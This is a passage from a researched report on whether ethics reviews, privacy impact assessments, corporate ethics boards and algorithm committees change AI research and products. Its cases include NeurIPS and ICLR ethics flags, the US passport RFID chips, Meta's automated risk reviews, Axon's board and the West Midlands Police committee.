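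Stanford HAI still uses the review. Its call for *2026 Seed Grants* requires the one-page statement and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. Recipients must submit a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call does not require them to state whether they kept their ethics commitments.

### Review when the paper is finished

AI conferences review research at the end of a project. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics review in 2020 and began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced these statements with a checklist. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier literature as showing that discussion of harms and limitations varied and that researchers struggled to put ethical principles into practice.

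In the ethics review, a technical reviewer who sees a problem flags the paper, and ethics specialists then comment on it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the specialists often just asked authors to discuss the issue in the paper, but in other cases recommended more experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the data and code. The table adds figures from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and the organisers' report the following year (NeurIPS, 2023).

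| NeurIPS year and track | Papers flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, main | 265 of 9,122 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected on ethical grounds |
| 2021, datasets | 10 | 1 rejected partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022, main | 419 | 103 had no apparent ethical issue |
| 2022, datasets | 81 | 31 had confirmed issues, 4 of them severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance |
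| 2023, both | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported |

(The 2023 report gives slightly different totals for 2022.) The organisers rejected very few papers for ethical reasons. They intended this, since they described the process as educational. Conditional acceptance seems to have worked when they used it, as all eight papers accepted on conditions in 2021 eventually appeared at the conference.

Ethics flags are unreliable. In 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers took a lower flag rate in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but with flagging this inconsistent, it could also mean that reviewers were flagging differently.

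Outsiders can't easily find out what happened to individual papers. Hyland and Moss (2026) explain in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* that flagged papers carry no public label and that an ethics review becomes public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release it.

ICLR, another major AI conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews, so Nishi and colleagues could follow papers after rejection. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly count rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The team matched 446 of those to later public versions and compared the part that had worried the reviewer in the original and later versions.

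In 217 cases (49%), the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 papers (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as new safety evaluations, the removal of identifying details or tighter access to data. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected, a form of decoupling.

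The 17% figure does not measure how often ethics review succeeds. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in six of the 25 cases the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The study also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy the reviewers, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, so there is little evidence about motives.

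### Does earlier review work better?

Stanford's 58% counts people who felt some influence, while ICLR's 17% counts visible changes to methods or procedures, so the gap doesn't show that early review is more than three times as effective. The closest Stanford equivalent is 25%, the share of interviewees (four of 16) who could name a change. With so few interviews, the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to about half. The two groups also differ, since HAI had chosen to fund the Stanford projects while ICLR had turned down most of the flagged papers.

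The better evidence for early review comes from individual cases. One Stanford team could not act on the panel's advice because it had already collected its data. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers rejected a paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper.

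Timing may matter less, however, than what reviewers can withhold. The ESR can hold up a grant, and the NeurIPS organisers could refuse to publish the eight papers that had conditions attached. ICLR's reviewers lose their influence once they reject a paper, because the authors can submit it elsewhere. Computer security conferences face the same problem. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a common argument against rejecting papers on ethical grounds is that another venue may publish them. A late review with a firm condition could therefore change more than an early one that only gives advice.

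Early reviewers also have less information. The Stanford panel reads a plan, while conference reviewers can see what the researchers did. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers found papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A proposal might not have mentioned those datasets.

HAI could test the effect of its review fairly easily by randomly choosing which low-risk proposals go to the faculty panel. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff could screen out about half the proposals beforehand, so there would be plenty to choose from. The result would apply only to low-risk projects, where review has the least to change.

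## Do privacy impact assessments change the systems they assess?

Stanford's ethics panel can hold up a grant until researchers answer its questions. Privacy impact assessments (PIAs) rarely come with that power, because the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment and usually has one of its own officials approve it. The organisation can complete a PIA by rethinking a design or by describing one it has already chosen.

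### When the law requires an assessment

The US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments. *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002* (2003), issued by the Office of Management and Budget, applies this requirement to new technology and to new electronic collections of identifiable information from ten or more members of the public. Agencies must also update an assessment when they make certain changes to an existing system, such as merging databases or adding data from a commercial supplier. National security systems are exempt, and so are systems that hold information only about government staff and contractors.

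In the assessment, the agency describes what information it will collect, why, how it will use it and whom it will share it with. It also explains how people can refuse or consent, how it will keep the information secure, and whether the system falls under the Privacy Act of 1974, a law on government records. It must then identify the choices it made "as a result of performing the PIA". Because agencies normally have to publish the assessment, following this instruction would give the public a list of design changes. For major systems, the agency must also compare alternatives and justify the final design, though it may use a checklist for simple databases. The assessment needs approval from an official who is neither writing it nor buying the system.

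European Union law applies to companies as well as public bodies. It always requires an assessment for large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, large-scale monitoring of public places, and automated evaluations of people that lead to legal or similarly serious decisions about them. Many AI systems that score people fall into the last category. In other cases, the organisation has to judge whether the risk is high, and *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, a guide from the British data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Where appropriate, the organisation must ask the people affected for their views. But the European rules on assessments do not require it to publish the document or list what it changed, so outsiders have less information than in the United States.

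### Passports and border forms

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two US departments handled privacy impact assessments for their planned use of radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which can be read without contact. The State Department planned to put the chips in American passports. The Department of Homeland Security planned to put them in the paper forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of US-VISIT, a programme that records visitors' arrivals and departures.

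Under the proposal the State Department published in February 2005, each passport's chip would hold the information printed on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph. Someone with a suitable reader might be able to copy the data without the owner noticing, which is called skimming, and use it to pick out Americans in a crowd. Staff had been discussing skimming since January 2003, but the department only ordered tests of the chip's weaknesses in February 2005, several months after it had completed the privacy impact assessment. That assessment was seven paragraphs on a page and a half and did not mention the chip technology or its risks. In the proposal, the department decided against encryption because the chip would hold only what anyone could already read on the page.

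Experts and foreign governments had warned the department about the chips, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's press release *Documents Show U.S. Ignored Security and Privacy Warnings On Passports*. By July 2005 the department was considering more protection in response to pressure from privacy advocates, according to RFID Journal's *Passport to Success* (2005). The final rule added a material in the cover that blocks skimming, a code that unlocks the data only for authorised readers, and encryption of the signal. The rollout slipped by a year. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the department never addressed whether a radio chip was the right technology for a passport.

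The chips in US-VISIT forms held only a number linked to the visitor's record in a database, so a stranger who scanned a form would learn nothing but the number. The Department of Homeland Security wrote two assessments, of 8 and 33 pages, which described the system's structure, who could see the data, and the measures against privacy threats. Its privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, who worried about how visitors could correct wrong information and how long the department would keep their data. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the department took such concerns into account in later assessments and in the final design, but they do not list the changes.

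Homeland Security abandoned the chips in 2007, after tests at five border crossings found reliability problems. The technology also could not show that the person leaving was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process made it much easier for outsiders to scrutinise the programme, and that this led the department to drop it. But the stated reasons concerned performance, so the department might have dropped the chips without a PIA.

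The State Department made three important design changes after publishing its plan, while Homeland Security's main protection, keeping personal data off the chip, was already in the plan it announced. Counting design changes would therefore make the State Department look like the better example. Homeland Security may have chosen its design in anticipation of having to write a PIA. But Bamberger and Mulligan do not describe an earlier version of that design, and the two assessments they cite date from 2004, before the department's July 2005 public notice about the chips. Their paper therefore shows that Homeland Security considered privacy much earlier than the State Department did, but not that writing the assessment caused it to.

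### Why the two departments behaved differently

Bamberger and Mulligan give most weight to the status of the privacy official. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it required the department to have a privacy officer, the first such post required by federal statute. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who took the post after holding the equivalent job at the Department of Commerce, reported directly to the secretary and was on the senior leadership team. She prevented both the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. She could also raise problems with Congress or the press, which gave managers a reason to listen to her. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration handled privacy along with many other duties, and that post was vacant for more than a year from 2005.

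Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who had negotiated privacy rules with the European Union. She placed privacy officers in the department's operating divisions, and US-VISIT had its own. Privacy specialists therefore worked alongside the people making design decisions instead of reading a form once the decisions were final. Privacy officers at private companies told Bamberger and Mulligan that this arrangement was essential in large organisations.

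The last factor is outside pressure. Congress and the White House paid little attention to PIAs, so Kelly persuaded the secretary to set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, mostly from business and universities. The committee met every quarter and questioned officials about their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research in which people thought harder about possible objections when they had to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. However, the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after it had written both 2004 assessments, so the committee can explain only what happened later. The evidence that outside pressure matters is clearer at the State Department, where public objections led to protections that the department had left out of its own plan.

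Two cases are too few to separate these explanations from other differences between the departments. Homeland Security was new and had fewer settled habits. The State Department was following international standards for electronic passports, which may have limited its choices. The legal duty also differed slightly. OMB defined the people protected as citizens and permanent residents and let agencies decide whether to assess systems about other foreigners, so Homeland Security could have skipped the US-VISIT assessments. Bamberger and Mulligan call their lessons tentative and stress how much depended on Kelly. After she resigned, the post was empty for ten months, and her successor had less expertise and less interest in expanding the role. Comparing the department's assessments before and after she left would be a better test of her influence, since the law and the department's mission stayed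 the same.

Even under Kelly's model, 76% of Homeland Security's covered systems had no complete or current PIA in the government's report for 2006, compared with 16% across all agencies. The share was 63% at the Department of Defense and 50% at the Environmental Protection Agency. Homeland Security had also developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, which Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to differences in terminology.

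Having an assessment on file is weak evidence that it is a good one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, wrote to the secretary of state in 2007 to complain about the assessments for the passport and for PASS Cards, another border document. In Senate testimony, CDT (2008) called them "woefully inadequate" and said it had never received a reply. It added that most of the State Department's assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 pages at Homeland Security.

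### What other studies have measured

The broadest review of the evidence is *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024). It covers 45 studies of how organisations use PIAs in practice, selected from 746 records found in four databases in November 2023. Thirty of the studies collected new evidence, 28 with qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews and four with surveys (two used both). The other 15 were mostly accounts of personal experience, opinion pieces and proposals for new methods.

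Iwaya and colleagues classify the studies by method and by reported advantages and drawbacks, but do not count how many measured a change to a system. They report that the studies contradict one another about whether PIAs are effective, and that most of the evidence comes from case studies and expert opinion. They rated only 5 of the 28 qualitative studies as adequately describing how the data were analysed. None of the four surveys reported confidence intervals. The survey with the most representative sample received answers from 17 of the 27 data protection authorities then in the European Union, but it mainly asked for their opinions.

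Eleven of the review's 45 studies are chapters of a single 2012 book, including Bamberger and Mulligan (2012), *PIA Requirements and Privacy Decision-Making in US Government Agencies*. That chapter argues that some agencies adopt PIAs to look legitimate while changing as little as possible. Because it is already part of the review's evidence for this criticism, it doesn't provide independent support.

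Practitioners in these studies describe benefits when the assessment starts early. Teams have to justify each piece of data they want to collect, developers become more aware of privacy, and changing the design is still cheap. A team that starts the assessment after choosing the system's structure and spending most of the money can change little.

Other practitioners describe assessments that staff complete as a routine step, file away and cite as a performance figure. Some organisations have no one to check whether engineers carried out the recommended measures. Some clients resist the recommendations and press for wording that hides the main problems from critics. Outside consultants find it hard to refuse because clients pay them, and in-house staff face similar pressure from their managers. As a result, organisations can complete assessments without changing the systems.

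These accounts are compatible with the US-VISIT case. A privacy officer with status and expertise can influence a design, and an organisation without one can treat the same assessment as paperwork. The disagreement is mostly about which outcome is more common. Case studies cannot show this because researchers choose cases that are interesting rather than typical.

Enforcement might make the useful kind of assessment more common. Bamberger and Mulligan compare PIAs with environmental impact statements, which a 1969 law requires for major federal projects. At first many agencies resisted or ignored the requirement. Then courts began issuing injunctions against projects with poor statements, and a White House council issued increasingly detailed instructions. Many observers now think the law made agencies take the environment seriously. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had challenged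 a PIA in court. One group had tried to obtain draft assessments of an airline passenger screening system, but in 2006 a federal court ruled that the agency could withhold them because they predated its decision. Researchers would need such drafts to see whether an assessment had changed a design.

European regulators have more power to intervene, but they depend on organisations to consult them. An organisation can avoid the compulsory consultation by listing enough measures to reduce a high risk on paper, so it has a reason to write a reassuring assessment as well as to build a safer system.

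### Assessing algorithms as well as data

Privacy assessments start from the use of personal data, so they can miss other harms from an AI system. The hospital team with the appointment software could encrypt patient records, limit who sees the predictions and delete old data, and its clinics could still double-book the patients who live furthest away. The American form mainly covers how an agency handles information, so it might not include the double-booking. A European assessment has to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, which gives reviewers more room to ask how the software treats patients.

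Iwaya and colleagues describe newer assessments that begin with these wider effects. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments that cover matters such as elections, the protection of children and mental well-being. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament backed in 2023 would have required organisations using high-risk AI to consider harm to marginalised groups and the environment. Iwaya and colleagues recommend carrying out these assessments together with the privacy assessment, since a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. For instance, an organisation might need to collect data on patients' ethnicity to find out whether its software discriminates. They discuss what the laws require but not whether the assessments have changed any systems.

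### Meta's reviews and the move to automation

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new features continually. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised the company since a 2012 agreement over its handling of personal information, and Meta paid a record $5 billion fine in connection with a 2019 FTC order. Current and former employees say in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) that the 2012 agreement made privacy reviews compulsory. Reviewers asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it, a veto that most people who write privacy impact assessments do not have.

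In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and sets requirements that the team must verify it has met before launch. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those whose teams ask for more feedback. Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

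Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, had told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters, so European users might see less change.

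In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), which also relays reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing down products. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine work. Protti wrote in a memo that standardised, automated reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

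Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, argued that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected Meta to prevent fewer harmful product changes before launch under its automation plan. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of each new product regularly finds problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, saying that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

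The change weakens two of the factors that Bamberger and Mulligan credit for US-VISIT. Meta now employs fewer specialists, and the team launching a product has more say over whether an independent person examines it. Outside pressure remains, but its future form is uncertain. A lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the $5 billion settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

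Automation could still lead to more design changes in ordinary cases. An automated system can attach the same requirement to every feature that uses location data, while a busy person might forget it. But the system relies on the team's answers. If the team has not noticed that strangers could use a feature to find teenagers, it will probably not mention this in the questionnaire, and the AI may miss the risk. A human reviewer who knows of a similar problem with an earlier product might ask about it. The team also checks its own compliance with the requirements, which is where practitioners in the scoping review often saw PIAs fail.

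Neither Meta's statement to Allyn and Bond nor the published extracts from Protti's memo include an example of a product that review made safer, under the old process or the new one. Meta's assurances about privacy also deserve some caution, since Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data privacy practices.

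Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing its audits. It could give a random sample of automatically approved projects to experienced reviewers, without telling them what the AI system decided, and count the design changes they would have required that the system did not. If there were hardly any, human review of those projects had mostly been adding delay. The same sample could show how often teams said they had met a requirement when the launched product did not meet it.

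## What have ethics boards and algorithm committees changed?

Meta keeps most of its product review results private. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, and West Midlands Police in England have both had advisory boards that published much of their advice, so outsiders can follow some products from proposal to use. Google dissolved its outside council in 2019, before the council had reviewed anything.

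### Face recognition on Axon's cameras

Axon launched its AI ethics board in April 2018. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that the company was then weighing whether to add face recognition to its cameras. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. By 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, policing and civil rights, whose job was to advise the company rather than approve its products. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings.

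The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. The technology performed poorly in the conditions in which police would use it, and it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. If accuracy improved, the board might accept a tool restricted to particular uses, rather than a platform that police could adapt as they liked, and it preferred that the cameras not keep the images they checked. The report also said that no city should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process.

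Axon accepted the main recommendation at once. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The board had not ruled the technology out permanently either, and planned to reconsider it if it met the board's conditions, according to *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* by the Policing Project, which is at New York University and provided the board's staff.

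The board's advice closed off an option that Axon had been considering, rather than removing a feature that engineers were building. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, although they were following the research. They were working on software that detects faces and recognises when the same face reappears in a video, so that police can obscure people before releasing footage. The board strongly supported this work. Nobody can say whether Axon would otherwise have added face matching to its products.

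The board also tried to influence how Axon thought about its products in general. At early meetings, Axon said it could not control how police used its products. Members replied that it could design products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit, and they reported that its leaders took the point seriously. But the board soon found it had too little time and expertise to examine everything. It received only a short briefing on the Taser 7, the Axon Body 3 camera and the Fleet 2 in-car system, and never deliberated about any of them.

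In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. As many as 50 officers were to wear them until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The cameras looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Another company, Corsight, supplied the matching software, and officers trained in face recognition reviewed possible matches, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

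In 2019 the board had discussed, but not endorsed, using the cameras to find a small group of people on a local "most wanted" list. Edmonton's list was far longer, with roughly one name for every 150 residents. Human review of each match is a safeguard against false alarms, but Edmonton's police may have chosen it for their own reasons. As for the democratic process, the city's police commission had looked at the project in September 2025 and raised no objection because it was only a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police also needed her approval, which they disputed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

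This evidence suggests that the board postponed face recognition on Axon's cameras by about six and a half years. The delay may have been useful, because the board's main objection was to accuracy, which can improve. But a postponement redirects development only if somebody checks, before work resumes, that the product now meets the board's conditions. By 2025 most of the people who had set those conditions had left the board, and a former chair was among those alarmed by the trial. The delay also applied only to Axon. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* noted that three police forces in Ontario were using technology from another supplier, Idemia.

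### The drone with a Taser

The members left over a different product, a Taser-armed drone that Axon wanted to build. The board spent more than a year studying the idea, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need, and they began writing a public report.

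A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith responded by proposing drones to stop school shootings, as Barrett (2022) reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. Axon would install the drones in advance in schools and other public places, surround them with cameras streaming live video, and use AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered this use. It had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and its members pleaded with the company to hold back the announcement.

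Nine members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. The company said the same day that it was pausing work on the drone, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith said the public discussion had helped the company better appreciate how complex the issue was.

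The board had just voted to advise against the product when Axon announced a much broader version of it. Axon paused the plan only after members resigned, but other people had criticised it too, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. A member can also use resignation as pressure only once. When the members left, Axon lost the advisers who knew the project best, along with their list of controls for a smaller pilot. If the four members who voted for that pilot were right that it could save lives, the pause also meant losing a chance to save them.

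By September 2023, Axon had bought a company that makes drones for the military, The Markup reported. So, judging by the published accounts, the dispute halted one weapon but did not change the direction of the business.

The departing members credited their work with some earlier successes, including Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media sites. They were not neutral judges of their own influence, but they were leaving in protest, had little reason to flatter the company, and acknowledged that Axon had rejected some of their advice. The withdrawal is probably a better example of the board's influence than the face recognition decision, because Axon gave up a tool it had already made.

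### A police committee in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police has a Data Analytics Lab, where data scientists build tools such as models that predict reoffending. Since 2019 a committee of volunteers, including experts in law, human rights and data science, has advised on these projects. The office of the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created the committee and runs its meetings. The committee can ask for more information or advise the force to approve, amend or reject a project, but the chief constable decides.

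Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who has chaired the committee since it began, is also the main source of research on it. Oswald (2022), in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, analysed the published minutes for April 2019 to September 2020, when the committee reviewed 18 projects. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, combined the committee's papers with interviews of 26 people: ten committee members, six police officers or data scientists, and ten community representatives. The committee has since become an ethics panel with a wider remit, and its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes recent projects. The table covers six tools from these sources.

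| Tool | What the committee advised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most Serious Violence, which predicts who will commit a gun or knife offence within two years | Do not proceed, because the predictions are poor and there are too few safeguards on what police do with them | Shelved, partly because of the advice |
| Integrated Offender Management model, which predicts which offenders will move on to high-harm crime | Concern about records of stop-and-searches in which officers found nothing | The Lab removed those records; the tool was in a test version in 2024 |
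| Community Tension, meant to predict violence from reports of local tension | Praised the Lab for its critical approach | The Lab dropped the project because the reports did not predict violence |
| Andi-Esra, a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls | Tell callers that it is not a person, and plan for calls it cannot handle | Both changes made; now in service |
| Video Analytics, which searches footage for objects | Use it only for serious crimes | The panel's concerns contributed to the policy on its use |
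| Stalking model, which estimates the risk of serious harm | Concern about errors and predictive policing; bring it back after more work | Returned for development |

The clearest design change was to the offender model. With the original data, a search in which the police found nothing could still have affected a person's predicted risk, and police search some groups much more often than others. The Lab removed the records of these searches, according to its briefing papers. A police interviewee said that the model remained as accurate and effective as before, so in this case the protection seems to have had little effect on performance.

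The chatbot is another good example, though the evidence comes from the panel's own report to the body that oversees the force. Callers now learn that they are talking to a machine, and they can bypass it to reach a person. These changes affect what the service does for someone who is confused, speaks little English or should have dialled 999. Anyone can check them by ringing the number.

The committee's effect on the violence model is harder to judge. The model's precision was 38% at best, meaning that at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would have been false alarms. Police might have visited some of them. An interviewee from the police side confirmed that the committee's objections were part of the reason for dropping the project. But the developers also found a coding error that had made an earlier precision figure too high, and they might have abandoned the model for that reason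 even without the committee.

The offender model had the same precision, 38%, when the Lab tested it on data from September 2021 to April 2022. The committee received this evaluation in November 2022, and its minutes record no comment on the fall in precision since the first tests. It may have been reasonable to treat the two models differently. The violence model lacked safeguards against coercive action, while staff who used the offender model seem to have relied on it mainly in borderline cases, if at all. The Lab was also rebuilding the offender model, and early results were much better. Still, Oswald and colleagues suggest that volunteers may struggle to see what such changes in precision mean, which could let a tool get worse after a committee has improved it.

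People can also misremember who changed what. One committee member recalled advising the Lab to build the offender model only from data on people whom police had charged, not on suspects. But according to the papers, the Lab had not included data on people who were only suspects to begin with. In 2022 the Lab's own evaluation recommended adding such data, because offender managers already used it and it could help them intervene earlier. Some committee members worried that this would undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people flagged. The two sides were still discussing it in June 2024.

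Interviewees disagreed about the committee's influence. One member said that it improved almost everything it considered, while another thought that the Lab's revisions did not always address the problem the committee had raised. One police interviewee could not remember ignoring any recommendation. Another complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they did not legally need. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* reports the study's finding that the committee did not impede operational policing. That may be true in general, but the complaint suggests that the committee did delay some tools.

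The interviews also contain direct evidence that people changed their work in anticipation of review, which is rare in research on ethics review. One member of the Lab or police described telling colleagues who brought in an idea that "we're not really prepared to stand in front of the Ethics Committee" with the proposal in that form, and suggesting that they think about how the committee would respond. A colleague said the Lab now paid attention to human rights, but was less sure whether it did so because the committee was watching or because its staff thought it right.

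The people who study the committee are close to it. Oswald discusses the risk of being too supportive as its chair. The team recruited interviewees partly through the commissioner's office and took steps to limit conflicts of interest where a researcher already knew a participant. The team could watch only two tools in operation. It also criticised the committee's working methods because the committee had no reliable way to learn how police used a tool after launch, and no public document tracked whether the force had followed each recommendation. The committee cannot carry out its own audits or investigations, and it sees only the projects that others bring to it.

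### Committees that approve models in hospitals and banks

Some organisations give their reviewers more power than Axon or West Midlands Police did. At Duke University Health System in North Carolina, a programme called ABCDS Oversight reviews algorithms that help clinicians make decisions. Each model has to pass several checkpoints during its development and use, and can be stopped at each one. The programme covered 52 models when its founders described it in print, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of such schemes.

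According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, the checkpoints divide a model's life into four phases. In the development phase, the team measures how well the model performs on past records. The next phase is a "silent evaluation", in which the model runs in the hospital before it influences anyone's care. Suppose a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate does well on old records but flags half the ward when it runs on current ones. The reviewers would see the problem while the alerts were still hidden, and the developers could raise the threshold or retrain the model. The police committee had no comparable stage for seeing a tool in operation, and hospitals that use models without local evaluation also lack this check.

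The programme oversees 52 models, a count that measures how much it covers but not what it changes. Assessing its effect on patients would require knowing how many models changed at each checkpoint, how many never went into use, and how many the hospital later retired.

Other committees have similar trouble describing their results. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort of the research institute RTI International interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, out of 35 they contacted. Eight of the interviewees had an internal committee that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Only the two finance committees and three of the health committees could decide whether a project went ahead.

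The finance committees and some of the health ones examined every model. Others reviewed only documents, or only the projects that developers chose to bring them. Some boards reviewed a project several times during development, which gave developers feedback in time to improve the model and let the board approve it with conditions.

When Hadley and colleagues asked how the boards measured success, four of the eight had no measure that the interviewee could name, and two of those were still deciding on one. The other four counted quite different things:

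| Committee | What it counted as success | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Approvals given, and problems caught before deployment | A lenient board approves more; careless teams give it more problems to catch |
| Health | Tools registered, reviews completed and their outcomes | A busy board may change little |
| Finance | Findings that teams had failed to resolve by the deadline | A board that finds few problems has few overdue ones |
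| Finance | No public failures | Luck, or failures that nobody notices |

The number of overdue findings is the most useful of these measures for judging whether review changes a system, because it tracks whether problems get fixed after the meeting. The number of problems caught is the next most useful. Interviewees in health and finance said they wanted to track these catches better, since they mostly had anecdotes, but none could say what number would count as success.

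Hadley and colleagues conclude that these boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its AI. Their evidence is the opinions of practitioners interviewed in mid-2023. They recruited some of them at conferences, including one on fairness and accountability in algorithms, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. It is also too small to show how common such boards are. None of the interviewees thought IRBs could do the job alone, partly because IRBs are not designed to monitor a system for years after launch.

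13 of the 17 interviewees mentioned money, the most common obstacle. Seven of them said that governance seemed to lose money because it slowed development. But two people in finance and health said their organisations would not compromise on review even when it was expensive, because the welfare of customers and patients came first. Their industries were also already used to checking risky models. Ten interviewees said that fitting in with existing procedures was a condition of success, and six said the same of support from senior managers.

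One interviewee said that people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because companies judge staff by the code they produce and give them no credit for preventing accidents.

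## What have product reviews inside technology companies changed?

Microsoft has reviewed high-risk uses of AI since 2019 and publishes an annual report on the work. Outsiders can learn how many products its staff review and which safeguards some of those products have, but they learn much less about what the reviewers changed.

### Which products Microsoft reviews

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a team needs a "Sensitive Use" review if the foreseeable use or misuse of its system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, contribute to serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For example, a system might help decide who gets health care first, a faulty factory safety alarm might contribute to an injury, or cameras that analyse crowds might discourage people from protesting.

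Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews and advises the product team on safeguards. The company also prohibits some uses. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), it expanded its list of restricted uses to match the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

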